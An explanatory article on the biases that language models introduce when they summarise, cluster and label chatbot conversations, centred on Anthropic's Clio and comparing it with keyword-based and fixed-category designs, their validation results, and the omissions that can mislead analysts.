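# Biases that language models add when they summarise and label groups of conversations

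## How do thousands of conversations become a list of labelled groups?

Companies that run AI chatbots have records of millions of conversations and want to know what people use the chatbots for. A common method starts with a language model writing a short description of each conversation. A grouping program then gathers similar descriptions, and a language model names each group. The analyst works from the list of names, such as "Explain and analyze cancer immunology research and treatments", each with a count beside it.

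Analysts often know the conversations only through these names, so a model that habitually describes angry exchanges in mild terms, or harmless ones in alarming terms, will mislead them about the users. Such biases can enter wherever a model chooses words.

The most fully documented tool of this kind is Clio, built by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's steps and prints its main prompts, the written instructions that the models receive. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, according to a notice dated 24 August 2026 on the post that announced it (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024). Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) still refers readers to the 2024 paper for details and treats the current prompts as substantially the same.

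### Why a machine does the reading

Users send Claude millions of messages a day, too many for people to read. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running 100,000 conversations through Clio at $48.81. Of that, $45 went to the model that describes single conversations (the summariser) and $3.75 to the model that names the groups (the labeller). Both were versions of Claude, but the labeller was more capable and cost twelve times as much per word of input. Of the two, only the summariser read the conversations themselves.

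Privacy is another reason to use a language model instead of human reviewers. People tell chatbots about their health, their money and their employers' business, and a company would have trouble defending a decision to let staff browse this material. Human review is also repetitive, and some of the content is distressing.

A less obvious reason is that nobody knows in advance what to look for. Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) catch only the problems that somebody thought to test. Clio instead forms its groups from the data. Some were merely odd, such as a group of people asking Claude to count the r's in "strawberry". Others were useful for enforcement. In one large group, conversations spread over many accounts all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across accounts did,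 so Anthropic removed the accounts.

### From a conversation to a name

A Clio run starts with a random sample of conversations, such as one million from Claude.ai from 17 to 24 October 2024. For each conversation, Clio answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code computes some of the answers, such as the number of turns. The summariser produces the rest, such as the answer to "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?"

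For open-ended facets, the answer must be in English, run to at most two sentences, and contain no proper nouns or personal details. The prompt also includes instructions on how to treat harmful content, which have a separate effect on the wording. Anthropic supplies the opening words of the answer. When the question is what the user wanted, the summariser completes the sentence "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", so even a conversation that covered four subjects is summarised as one request. In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assumed that an average conversation is ten times as long as the answer about it.

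Next, a separate embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers. These numbers act as a position in space, with summaries of similar meaning close together. The position depends only on the summary, but the summary depends on the question it answers. If the facet asked about the user's prompting style instead of the topic, different conversations would end up close together.

Clio then groups the positions with k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centre points in the space, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance from the summaries to their nearest centres, Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖², where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i*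 and *c*ⱼ is centre *j*. Every conversation ends up in exactly one group, or cluster. Tamkin and colleagues describe the variety of conversations as continuous, without natural gaps, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. They do not publish their values of *k*, because an abuser could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice.

For each cluster, the labeller then receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside it and, for contrast, the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to its centre. The labeller writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should fit most of the cluster and distinguish it from its neighbours. The overview in the Clio paper says the labeller examines "sample conversations", but the appendix shows that it works from summaries.

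A run can yield thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so the labeller builds a hierarchy above them. Clio embeds the cluster names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges near-duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best (it must pick one), and renames each category to match its contents. These steps repeat for each higher level, and the number of groups is multiplied each time by (*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L*−1)), where *L* is the number of levels and *n*_top and *n*_base are the numbers of groups at the top and bottom. With three levels, 1,000 clusters can become 100 categories and then 10.

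Two filters protect privacy. Clio drops any cluster below a minimum number of conversations or separate accounts. More recently, according to Anthropic, it has also merged undersized clusters, so some published groups combine distinct activities. A model acting as privacy auditor then rates each name and description from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (identifies nobody). In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. Anthropic switches both filters off for safety investigations, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

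| Step | What does the work | What it receives | What is already out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Language model | The conversation | Nothing |
| Embedding | Embedding model | The summary | The user's own words, tone and names |
| Grouping | k-means | Lists of numbers | All text |
| Naming | Language model | 50 summaries from the cluster, 50 from outside it | The conversations, and the cluster's other summaries |
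| Hierarchy | Language model | Names and descriptions of clusters | The summaries |
| Privacy check | Language model | One name and description | Any evidence of whether the name is true |

Only the summariser receives the conversation itself. If its summary is slanted, the labeller cannot check it against the original and will normally treat the slanted wording as fact. The slant also affects the embedding, which can put the conversation in the wrong cluster. Suppose a user spends an hour tormenting the chatbot in a role-play and the summary mentions only "a creative writing exercise". The conversation is then grouped with short stories and poems, and the labeller of the cluster where it belonged never receives its summary.

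This distance from the text matters more now that outsiders use the tool. Anthropic (2026) reported a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own facet questions, and Anthropic ran them over roughly 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. The researchers received categories and percentages, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's own staff rework a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a misphrased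 prompt had led to misleading cluster descriptions. It advises the partners to read the names as interpretations of the conversations, not as an objective measure of their content.

### One question about Roblox, followed to the top

Tamkin and colleagues print six WildChat conversations with everything Clio produced from them. One comes from a player of Jailbreak, a game on the online platform Roblox in which players form teams called crews. The player asked why their crew would want to play ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online rather than offline. They ended by asking the chatbot not to dwell on "generic stuff" such as skill improvement, which they typed in mocking alternate capitals.

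The summary describes a request for reasons why the crew might want to "engage in ranked 3v3 matches against top crews", beyond generic skill improvement. It omits Roblox, as the ban on proper nouns requires, but includes the name of the game. It also loses the sarcasm. The player asked about playing when the top crews are online compared with when they are offline, but the summary is about playing against them. That is a reasonable guess at what the player had in mind, since a crew that plays while the top crews are online may well have to face them, but it omits the comparison, which was the whole question.

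The cluster is named "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". This leaves out the particular game and the crew, as a name for a whole group should. The category one level up, "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", also covers sports business. The top-level category is "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". That name doesn't mention games, and it refers to creating content, although the Roblox player had not asked the chatbot to create anything.

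No single step is clearly a mistake, but an analyst who used only the top-level categories to measure how much people talk to chatbots about games would get a wrong answer. The analyst would find another of the six conversations, about adding a character to the game Minecraft, under a category for video game development, but would miss the Roblox player. We can't estimate how often this happens from six examples picked for illustration, but they do show how easily it could.

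### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Losing detail biases a study of many conversations only if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose a summariser rates 1,000 conversations for seriousness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the true average is 3. If it gets every conversation wrong by one point, too high or too low with equal chance, the errors largely cancel, and the reported average will typically be off by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03 of a point. A second summariser is more often right, rating 700 conversations correctly and the other 300 one point too low, but it reports an average of 2.7. With a million conversations, the first summariser would typically be off by 0.001, while the second would still report 2.7 if it made the same error on 30% of them.

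In general, the error on conversation *i* is *b* + *r*ᵢ, where *b* is the systematic bias, which is the same for every conversation, and *r*ᵢ is noise that averages zero. Over *n* independent conversations, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but *b* does not change. The percentage of correct answers does not reveal this bias. The second summariser scores 70% and the first scores zero, yet the first gives the better average.

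The labeller has instructions to choose a cluster name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two. A mistake in one summary out of 50 will therefore probably not affect the name, but a habit of phrasing shared by 30 of them is likely to appear in it.

A sorting model can overstate how common a rare topic is even when its error rate is the same in both directions. Suppose 10 conversations in 1,000 concern the topic, and the model misfiles 2% of conversations at random, in both directions. It will miss almost none of the 10 but wrongly add about 20 of the other 990, so it will report the topic as about three times as common as it is. The errors cancel only if the number of conversations wrongly added matches the number missed, which seldom happens for rare topics.

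### Keywords and fixed lists

Clio's design is not the only one. Researchers at Google objected that its privacy rests on a model obeying an instruction to leave out personal details, which nobody can guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replaced the instruction with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far any one record can affect the output. A procedure *M* meets the limit if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one conversation and any set of outcomes *E*,

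Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that nobody can tell from the output whether a given conversation was in the data.

The early steps resemble Clio's. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers. A noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The naming step is quite different. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a set list of about 200. The software adds random noise to the keyword counts and passes the most frequent keywords to the labeller. Knop and Liu (2025) stress in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the labeller never sees the conversations in the cluster. It does not see the summaries either.

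The summariser's wording therefore cannot pass directly into a label, but its judgement still can, because in the prompt that Liu and colleagues print, the model picks keywords from the summary. The labels are also limited to what the keywords on the list can express. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the chatbot speaks Russian. Their simplified copy of Clio files this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while the keyword version files it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a term like "Russian" may not be on the list.

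Tightening the privacy settings also reduced the number of clusters, from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of the non-private version's topics that remained, from 0.72 to 0.08. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation but could not determine which. Yet when a language model judged the two sets of labels, it preferred the keyword version in 62 to 70% of comparisons. The Russian example suggests a reason to distrust that judgment, and Liu and colleagues think human judges might be better at noticing the lost detail.

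Google has since applied the method to 2.1 million conversations in which people used its Gemini chatbot to make or edit images (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*). The researchers combined five categories written in advance, roughly 800 machine-named clusters within them, and 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, with the answers reported as percentages per cluster. They left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. For the category of viral and social images, staff read the cluster titles and summaries and kept only the clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press and social media. The machine's wording therefore affected which conversations in that category were included in the study.

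The third design does not use machine-written names. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations that a panel of people in the United States agreed to share. The researchers set a fixed list of 28 subjects. A language model then read the person's side of 3.4 million conversations, from July 2025 to June 2026, and chose the main subject of each from the list. Because the list is fixed, the names cannot become milder or more alarming, and they mean the same thing in every month and for every group of users. However, a use that the researchers did not foresee can only go into a leftover category for conversations that were unclear or not on the list.

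Even with a fixed list of subjects, the results depend on the model's judgement and on the question it is asked. Health was the largest of the 28 subjects, the main topic of 10.2% of conversations. When Rutgers University instead had a classifier check every conversation for health, including emotional support, the figure was 22%. Both figures may be right, because a conversation can involve health without being mainly about it. A request for help with a letter to one's boss about a bad back, for example, is mainly about work, and a design that allows one subject per conversation will count it there.

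## How accurate have the summaries and labels proved to be?

The fullest published test of such a tool is still the one in the Clio paper of December 2024. Tamkin and colleagues checked each step by hand on real conversations, then ran the tool on invented conversations whose topics they knew. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, wrote the summaries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the labels. Both models date from 2024, but Anthropic was still citing a result from this test in August 2026, when it advised outside researchers on how to read the tool's output.

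### Checking each step by hand

Raters read 200 conversations and judged "whether the summary accurately reflects the exchange". Half of the conversations were a random sample from Claude.ai. In the other half, Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the last turn as potentially harmful. The raters accepted 93% of the summaries for the random conversations and 98% for the flagged ones.

With 100 conversations in each group, that is seven failures against two. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

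(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is roughly 86 to 97% for the random conversations and 93 to 99% for the flagged ones. These overlap, and if nine failures fell at random into two equal groups, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would come up nearly one time in five. The review therefore can't show that Clio summarises harmful conversations better than ordinary ones. It does make it unlikely that raters with the same standard would reject many more than 7% of the flagged summaries.

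Most of the failures were omissions. In long conversations on several topics, the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and it typically kept the more harmful ones. This may also have raised the score on flagged conversations, since a rater who finds the flagged request in the summary has little reason to reject it. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how often two raters agreed about a summary, so it is hard to know how strict the raters were.

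The raters also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters, about 32 per cluster. They judged the titles accurate for 99% of the 100 clusters of random conversations and 96% of the 83 clusters of flagged ones. The inaccurate titles in the second group were usually too generic about the type of harm. This error softens the description, but only about three titles in that group were inaccurate.

On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster named "analyze business case studies". The 3% figure reflects precision, the share of conversations under a label that belong there. The raters did not measure recall, the share of conversations belonging under a label that were placed there, which would have required searching the other clusters for missed conversations.

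This check could miss a softened summary. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate a correct assignment by quoting the conversation's summary, which suggests that the raters worked from summaries at this step. If so, a rater would accept "a creative writing exercise" in a cluster of creative writing, even if the user had spent the conversation tormenting the chatbot.

For the broader categories, the raters accepted 95% of the titles on random data and 99% on flagged data, whereas for the clusters the rate was higher on random data. The raters again checked one step at a time, comparing each category only with the clusters directly beneath it. A rater could therefore accept every step that took the Roblox player's question to "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

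Clio can also score how concerning a conversation is, from 1 to 5. On the same 200 conversations, the model's scores and the human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they use the scores only to compare conversations. It suits that purpose, but it cannot detect a constant bias. If the model rated every conversation one point too low, the order, and therefore the correlation, would stay the same. The sample also raised the correlation, because mixing flagged and random conversations gives a wider spread of scores than ordinary traffic, and a wide spread makes it easier to agree on the order.

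### Conversations with known topics

For the second test, Tamkin and colleagues listed 20 ordinary categories, such as financial planning, and 18 concerning ones, such as questions about making illegal drugs. A version of Claude trained to help without refusing divided each category into narrower topics. Claude then wrote opening messages on each topic, randomly varying their length, tone and language, and continued the conversations as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations and 19,488 concerning ones.

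Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. The researchers then gave it the list of true categories and had it assign each cluster to the best fit. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about equally well in all 15 languages. For the concerning conversations, it got 84% right. With so many conversations in each set, the gap of ten percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

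Tamkin and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap but do not say how much each contributed. They think Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects probably accounts for some of it. They also believe it made the invented conversations worse, since Claude wrote those too. Finally, some of the concerning categories overlap, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, so a reasonable choice of category could count as an error.

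These explanations have different consequences for real data. Evasive summaries would also hide harmful use in real traffic. Evasive test conversations would matter much less, because real users write their own messages and may be blunter. Overlapping categories are a problem only with the marking. The 84% figure therefore doesn't show whether the summaries soften a good deal or very little.

The test was also easier than the analyst's task. Clio only had to choose the best of 18 categories, so it might match even a vague cluster name like "Explain chemical procedures" to the illegal drugs category if no other category fit better. An analyst who saw only that name would probably assume the conversations were about homework. The dataset contained no ordinary conversations, and its concerning categories averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so the test could not show how much a rare topic's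 count would grow if ordinary conversations were wrongly added to it.

Tamkin and colleagues also let Clio build and name the whole hierarchy itself, then compared it with the true categories by eye and found that most of it looked sensible. Of 763 conversations asking for advice on academic cheating, Clio put the largest group under "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". It put the next largest under "conduct unethical scientific research or falsify results", which sounds much more serious than cheating on an essay. It also put a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", which Tamkin and colleagues call technically correct but suboptimal. An analyst looking for political conversations would be unlikely to open that category.

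### Why accurate summaries can still mislead

A summariser can score highly in these tests and still be systematically biased, because the scores do not measure the direction of the errors. If 5% of conversations are about self-harm, and a summariser with 97% accuracy errs only by describing some of them as something else, the reported share will be 2%.

A summary can also be slanted without being false. "The user expresses frustration with the assistant" is true of someone who sent the chatbot pages of abuse, so a rater who has to answer yes or no may well accept it. If every summary of an abusive conversation used that sentence, all of them could pass, but the labeller couldn't tell that the cluster was about abuse. Vague summaries are more likely to pass because they make fewer claims that could be false. The raters would have needed a different question, such as whether the summary was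 milder or harsher than the conversation.

### Checks on similar tools

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the manual review on Claude's traffic, because they cannot read the conversations. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel's similar complaint about AI companies' usage reports in general: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The nearest substitutes are studies of other chatbots and of public or donated conversations.

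One of them, *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of the summary itself. It covered 42,617 conversations in which people had uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote short summaries and gave each conversation one or two labels, from a list of ten, for the abilities it called for, such as reading text in an image. For 200 conversations, two people also chose labels, once from the conversation and once from its summaries.

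The labels people chose after reading the conversations and after reading the summaries agreed with an F1 of 0.73. For two sets of labels *A* and *B*, F1 is 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|), which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no labels. In a separate sample of 200, two people who read the same summaries agreed with an F1 of 0.78, so replacing the conversation with its summary changed the labels only slightly more than replacing the reader did. Ye and colleagues conclude that the summaries preserve the information needed for labelling.

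On another, less reassuring measure, the two sets of labels had nothing in common for 9% of conversations when the source changed, compared with 4% when the reader changed. Ye and colleagues do not report which labels gained or lost, so a consistent slant could be part of that difference. The model reached an F1 of 0.80 when it worked from summaries, but it was compared with people who had read the same summaries, so they could not have noticed what was missing either.

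Ye and colleagues also had the model draw up the list of abilities nine times, on data from Copilot and ChatGPT. After merging similar names by hand, they concluded that the runs consistently arrived at the same ten categories. But in the lists they print, only one run produced all ten, and seven of the nine had no category for document processing, even though the prompt had given the model six of the ten categories to start with. Clio has no such starting list, and Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters.

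Some researchers check the descriptions without human raters. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that the embedding of each model-written cluster description was closer to the centre of its own cluster than to the centre of any other. This shows that the descriptions can be told apart, but a label such as "Anxieties and Self-Perception Struggles" could pass this test and still be too mild for what people had written.

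OpenAI uses fixed categories, which are easier to check because a person can accept or reject each conversation's label. According to Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT*, the company tested the classifiers for its 2025 study of ChatGPT on 149 WildChat conversations, and the human annotators often disagreed. The topic classifier has 24 categories, so the test averaged about six conversations per category. OpenAI has since used the same prompts for Signals, its public dataset on ChatGPT use. The Signals documentation describes the labels as inferred categories.

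Other researchers have also used the prompts. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied them to Australian conversations in WildChat without a new manual check, citing earlier validation. The earlier check also used WildChat, so the conversations were similar, but a different model can make different mistakes with the same prompt. One company's accuracy figures are an even weaker guide to another's. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all matched conversations to O*NET, a US government list of work activities, but *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that they used different models and levels of detail.

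Borrowed categories can also be too broad for the question being studied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, took three of its four labels from the AI companies so that its results could be compared directly with their reports. Its researchers note that OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. Even if a classifier labelled every such question correctly, an analyst could not tell how many were about health. The researchers also note that they labelled the conversations with models from the same company whose product they were studying.

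### Topics and judgements

All of Clio's accuracy figures for summaries and clusters come from questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic's August 2026 guidance says that the 2024 paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the figures to support clusters built on them. Two of the three outside groups in Anthropic's pilot were studying such questions, including how people felt while using Claude and where collaboration with it broke down.

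Studies of other conversation data suggest that the warning matters. Most report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two people each label a random 90% of conversations "completed", they will agree 82% of the time, and their kappa will be about zero.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) checked topic labels on requests for advice. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) checked whether users' messages treated the chatbot as a collaborator or gave it orders. Its human comparison used a version of kappa for three people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) checked whether WildChat conversations ended with the task completed.

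| Label | Sample | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad topic (7 options) | 100 prompts | 0.72 | About 0.61 | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* |
| Narrow topic (25 options) | 100 prompts | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* |
| Collaborative or directive | 100 messages | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task | *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* |
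| Task completed, partly or not | 300 conversations | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* |

People agree with each other much less about judgements than about topics, so judgements often have no clear right answer for the model to match. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* accepts the errors in its topic labels because it uses topic only as a control variable. That is reasonable for this study, but it would not be for one whose main result is how common each topic is.

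*Adopt ≠ Adapt* examined the disagreements over the completion label and found that, apart from simple errors, the model was mostly responding to how concrete the task was, such as whether a conversation that began with "Hi" contained anything to complete. Someone who used this label to compare two groups of users might conclude that one group got better help when it had only asked for more definite things. The agreement figures also depended heavily on the sample, which contained equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels. The two annotators agreed with the model on 52% and 39% of the sample. These estimates rose to 72% and 81% when reweighted to match WildChat as a whole, so the annotator who had agreed with the model less now agreed with it more.

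Averaging across different kinds of labels can hide differences in accuracy between them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 76.8%, against 83.8% agreement between people, for a set of labels that includes both topics and the user's relationship with the chatbot. GPT-4o also failed to label conversations that exceeded its input limit, so the study lost some of its longest conversations. Clio's summariser had most of its failures on long conversations.

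At least one judgement made with Anthropic's tool has been checked against outside facts. To measure how much time coding agents save, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found a correlation. As with the concern scores, a constant bias would not show up in a correlation. If Claude overestimated every task by half, the correlation would be unchanged, but the calculated speed-up would be 50% too high.

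## Which conversations and details does a label leave out?

A cluster name in Clio has at most ten words and may stand for hundreds of conversations, so it must omit nearly everything people wrote. Most steps in the process favour whatever is most common or most prominent, so the same kinds of request tend to be left out each time.

### One request per conversation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula and then asks how to refuse a friend who wants a loan. Even if Clio's summary mentions both requests, the analyst will count the conversation under spreadsheets or friendship, but not both.

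As of May 2026, Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If each of those covers two, 1,000 conversations contain 1,100 topics, and a single label per conversation misses 100 of them (9%). The loss could be much larger for topics that people usually raise second. If 30 of the 1,000 conversations are mainly about loneliness and another 30 turn to it after a practical request, the clusters may show 3% when the true figure is 6%. Rutgers University's figure for health roughly doubled when it included every conversation that involved health at all, which suggests that gaps of this size do occur.

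The summariser may not receive the whole conversation. To compare languages, Tamkin and colleagues sampled individual replies by Claude and gave Clio each conversation only up to the sampled reply. If one reply is picked at random, Clio receives on average a little over half of the conversation's replies, and requests that tend to come late are more likely to be missing. To study how people use Claude in general, they sampled whole conversations.

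*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on what summarisers omit from a complete conversation. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write a one-paragraph summary of each of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, which were 4 to 20 turns long. They told it to be concise but include all necessary details. Human annotators found that 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one turn, not counting greetings. The figure rose to 73.4% when they counted any missing detail, but the researchers call that standard unrealistic, since summaries are supposed to leave things out.

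Most of the missing turns came from the middle of the conversation. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the conversations tended to open with greetings, which did not count, and partly because the summaries focused on the endings. When other models tried to detect the missing turns, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

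This result applies to chat logs more directly than most because the conversations were with a chatbot. However, the summaries retold each conversation in two to nine sentences, whereas Clio's summaries answer one question about it. Clio's summaries must therefore omit more of a long conversation, though omitting a turn is a fault only if the turn mattered to the question.

### Does the middle get lost?

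Researchers disagree about how far summarisers neglect the middle of a text. In *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) tested mainly small open models on 2,773 meetings, chats and service calls, and found that position had a stronger effect in shorter dialogues. Their short group centred on 667 tokens (words or pieces of words), not far from the 1,000 that Tamkin and colleagues assume for an average Claude conversation. However, their bias index is based on the difference between a score for favouring the start and one for favouring the end, so a summariser that skipped only the middle would appear almost unbiased.

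In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies exaggerated the problem. Many of those studies traced summaries back to their sources by looking for shared word sequences, which fails when a model rephrases. Rahimi and colleagues matched sentences by meaning instead. On news articles where people had marked the source sentences, their method was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for matching pairs of words.

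With this method, Rahimi and colleagues found that the five models they tested drew on later parts of the text slightly more than human summarisers did. In short everyday dialogues, the models used material from an average position of 0.43 to 0.45, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, compared with 0.40 for the human summaries. Order still made a difference when the researchers joined two dialogues together. Llama 3.2 took an average of 3.41 sentences from a dialogue when it came first and 2.58 from the same dialogue when it came second. Three of the other models favoured whichever dialogue came second.

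*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found more severe position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost none when models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It did not test summarising, but its findings are a reason for caution about Clio's original set-up, because the small summariser had to continue from supplied opening words and had no room to reason first.

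### Who gets left out of a debate

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested omission in more detail, using 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. Five models each summarised every debate. Another model then reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary alone. The researchers scored each reconstruction by how closely its meaning matched the original speech, so a speaker whom the summary ignored scored about zero. Three people checked 30 of the reconstructions and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

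The researchers fitted a curve to the scores:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²,

where μ is the expected score and *x* is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. Extra terms allow the curve to differ between methods of summarising. The published coefficients imply these scores:

| Model | First speaker, one step | Middle, one step | Last, one step | First speaker, in stages | Middle, in stages | Last, in stages |
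|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the models summarised a whole debate in one step, the Claude models represented the first speaker far better than those in the middle. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are much smaller, left out many of the middle speakers completely. GPT-5 represented speakers much more evenly. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly change the pattern for any of them.

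Splitting the task into stages worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combined the results. This made the scores more even, but partly by lowering the higher ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, scores rose for middle speakers but fell from 0.46 to 0.38 for first speakers. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a shorter version that went straight from the speech summaries to the debate summary. Their coefficients indicate that Phi-4 and Gemma 3 then favoured the last speakers even more than before.

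The Claude models' summaries also included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, though they reported other speakers about as accurately. Phi-4 showed a similar gap only when it summarised in stages, because its single-step summaries left out too many speakers of every party for any difference to show. The comparison adjusted for when people spoke but not for the length or style of their speeches, so differences in how the parties speak may explain some of the gap.

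Clio already works in stages, because it summarises each conversation separately. The labeller reads 50 summaries at once, but they are a random sample. If their order is random too, any extra attention to the first few adds noise, not a systematic bias. But if people tend to open a conversation with a practical request and bring up personal matters later, a summariser that gives more weight to openings will repeatedly leave out the personal matters. The party result is harder to apply, since a chatbot user does not compete with 24 other speakers for space in the summary. At most, it suggests that models may include some kinds of content more readily than others.

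### Ten eulogies among 500 speeches

The next selection happens when the labeller names a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 490 requests for help with wedding speeches and ten for help with eulogies. The labeller reads 50 of the 500 summaries. The chance that none of them is about a eulogy is

C(490, 50) / C(500, 50) = 450/500 × 449/499 × … × 441/491 ≈ 0.35,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The sample will contain exactly one eulogy about 39% of the time, two about 20% of the time, and three or more about 7% of the time.

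Even when the sample includes a eulogy, the name will probably not mention it, because the name has to reflect most of the summaries. A larger sample would not help, since only 2% of all 500 summaries are about eulogies. The same rule can exclude much larger minorities. If the cluster had 150 eulogies, the sample would contain about 15, and "Write wedding speeches and toasts" would still fit most of it. The two-sentence description is longer and, according to the prompt, should cover all the summaries, so analysts who read only the names may miss things that the descriptions mention.

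The accuracy checks would hardly notice, since a cluster with 2% eulogies would have beaten the 3% average for misplaced conversations.

Labels can also leave out a topic that many people mention if the mentions are spread thinly across clusters. If there were 100 clusters of 500 conversations, and 2% of the users in each mentioned a recent bereavement, that would be 1,000 people. They would be enough to fill two clusters, but probably no cluster name would refer to bereavement. An analyst could find them with a separate facet, but only if they thought to look for bereavement.

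However, labels do not always reflect the most common conversations in a cluster. Anthropic reports that names and descriptions tend to emphasise the most concerning ones, which can make the whole cluster sound worse than it was. Summaries of long conversations also tended to keep the harmful requests. Content that is both uncommon and harmless, such as the eulogies, is therefore the most likely to be left out.

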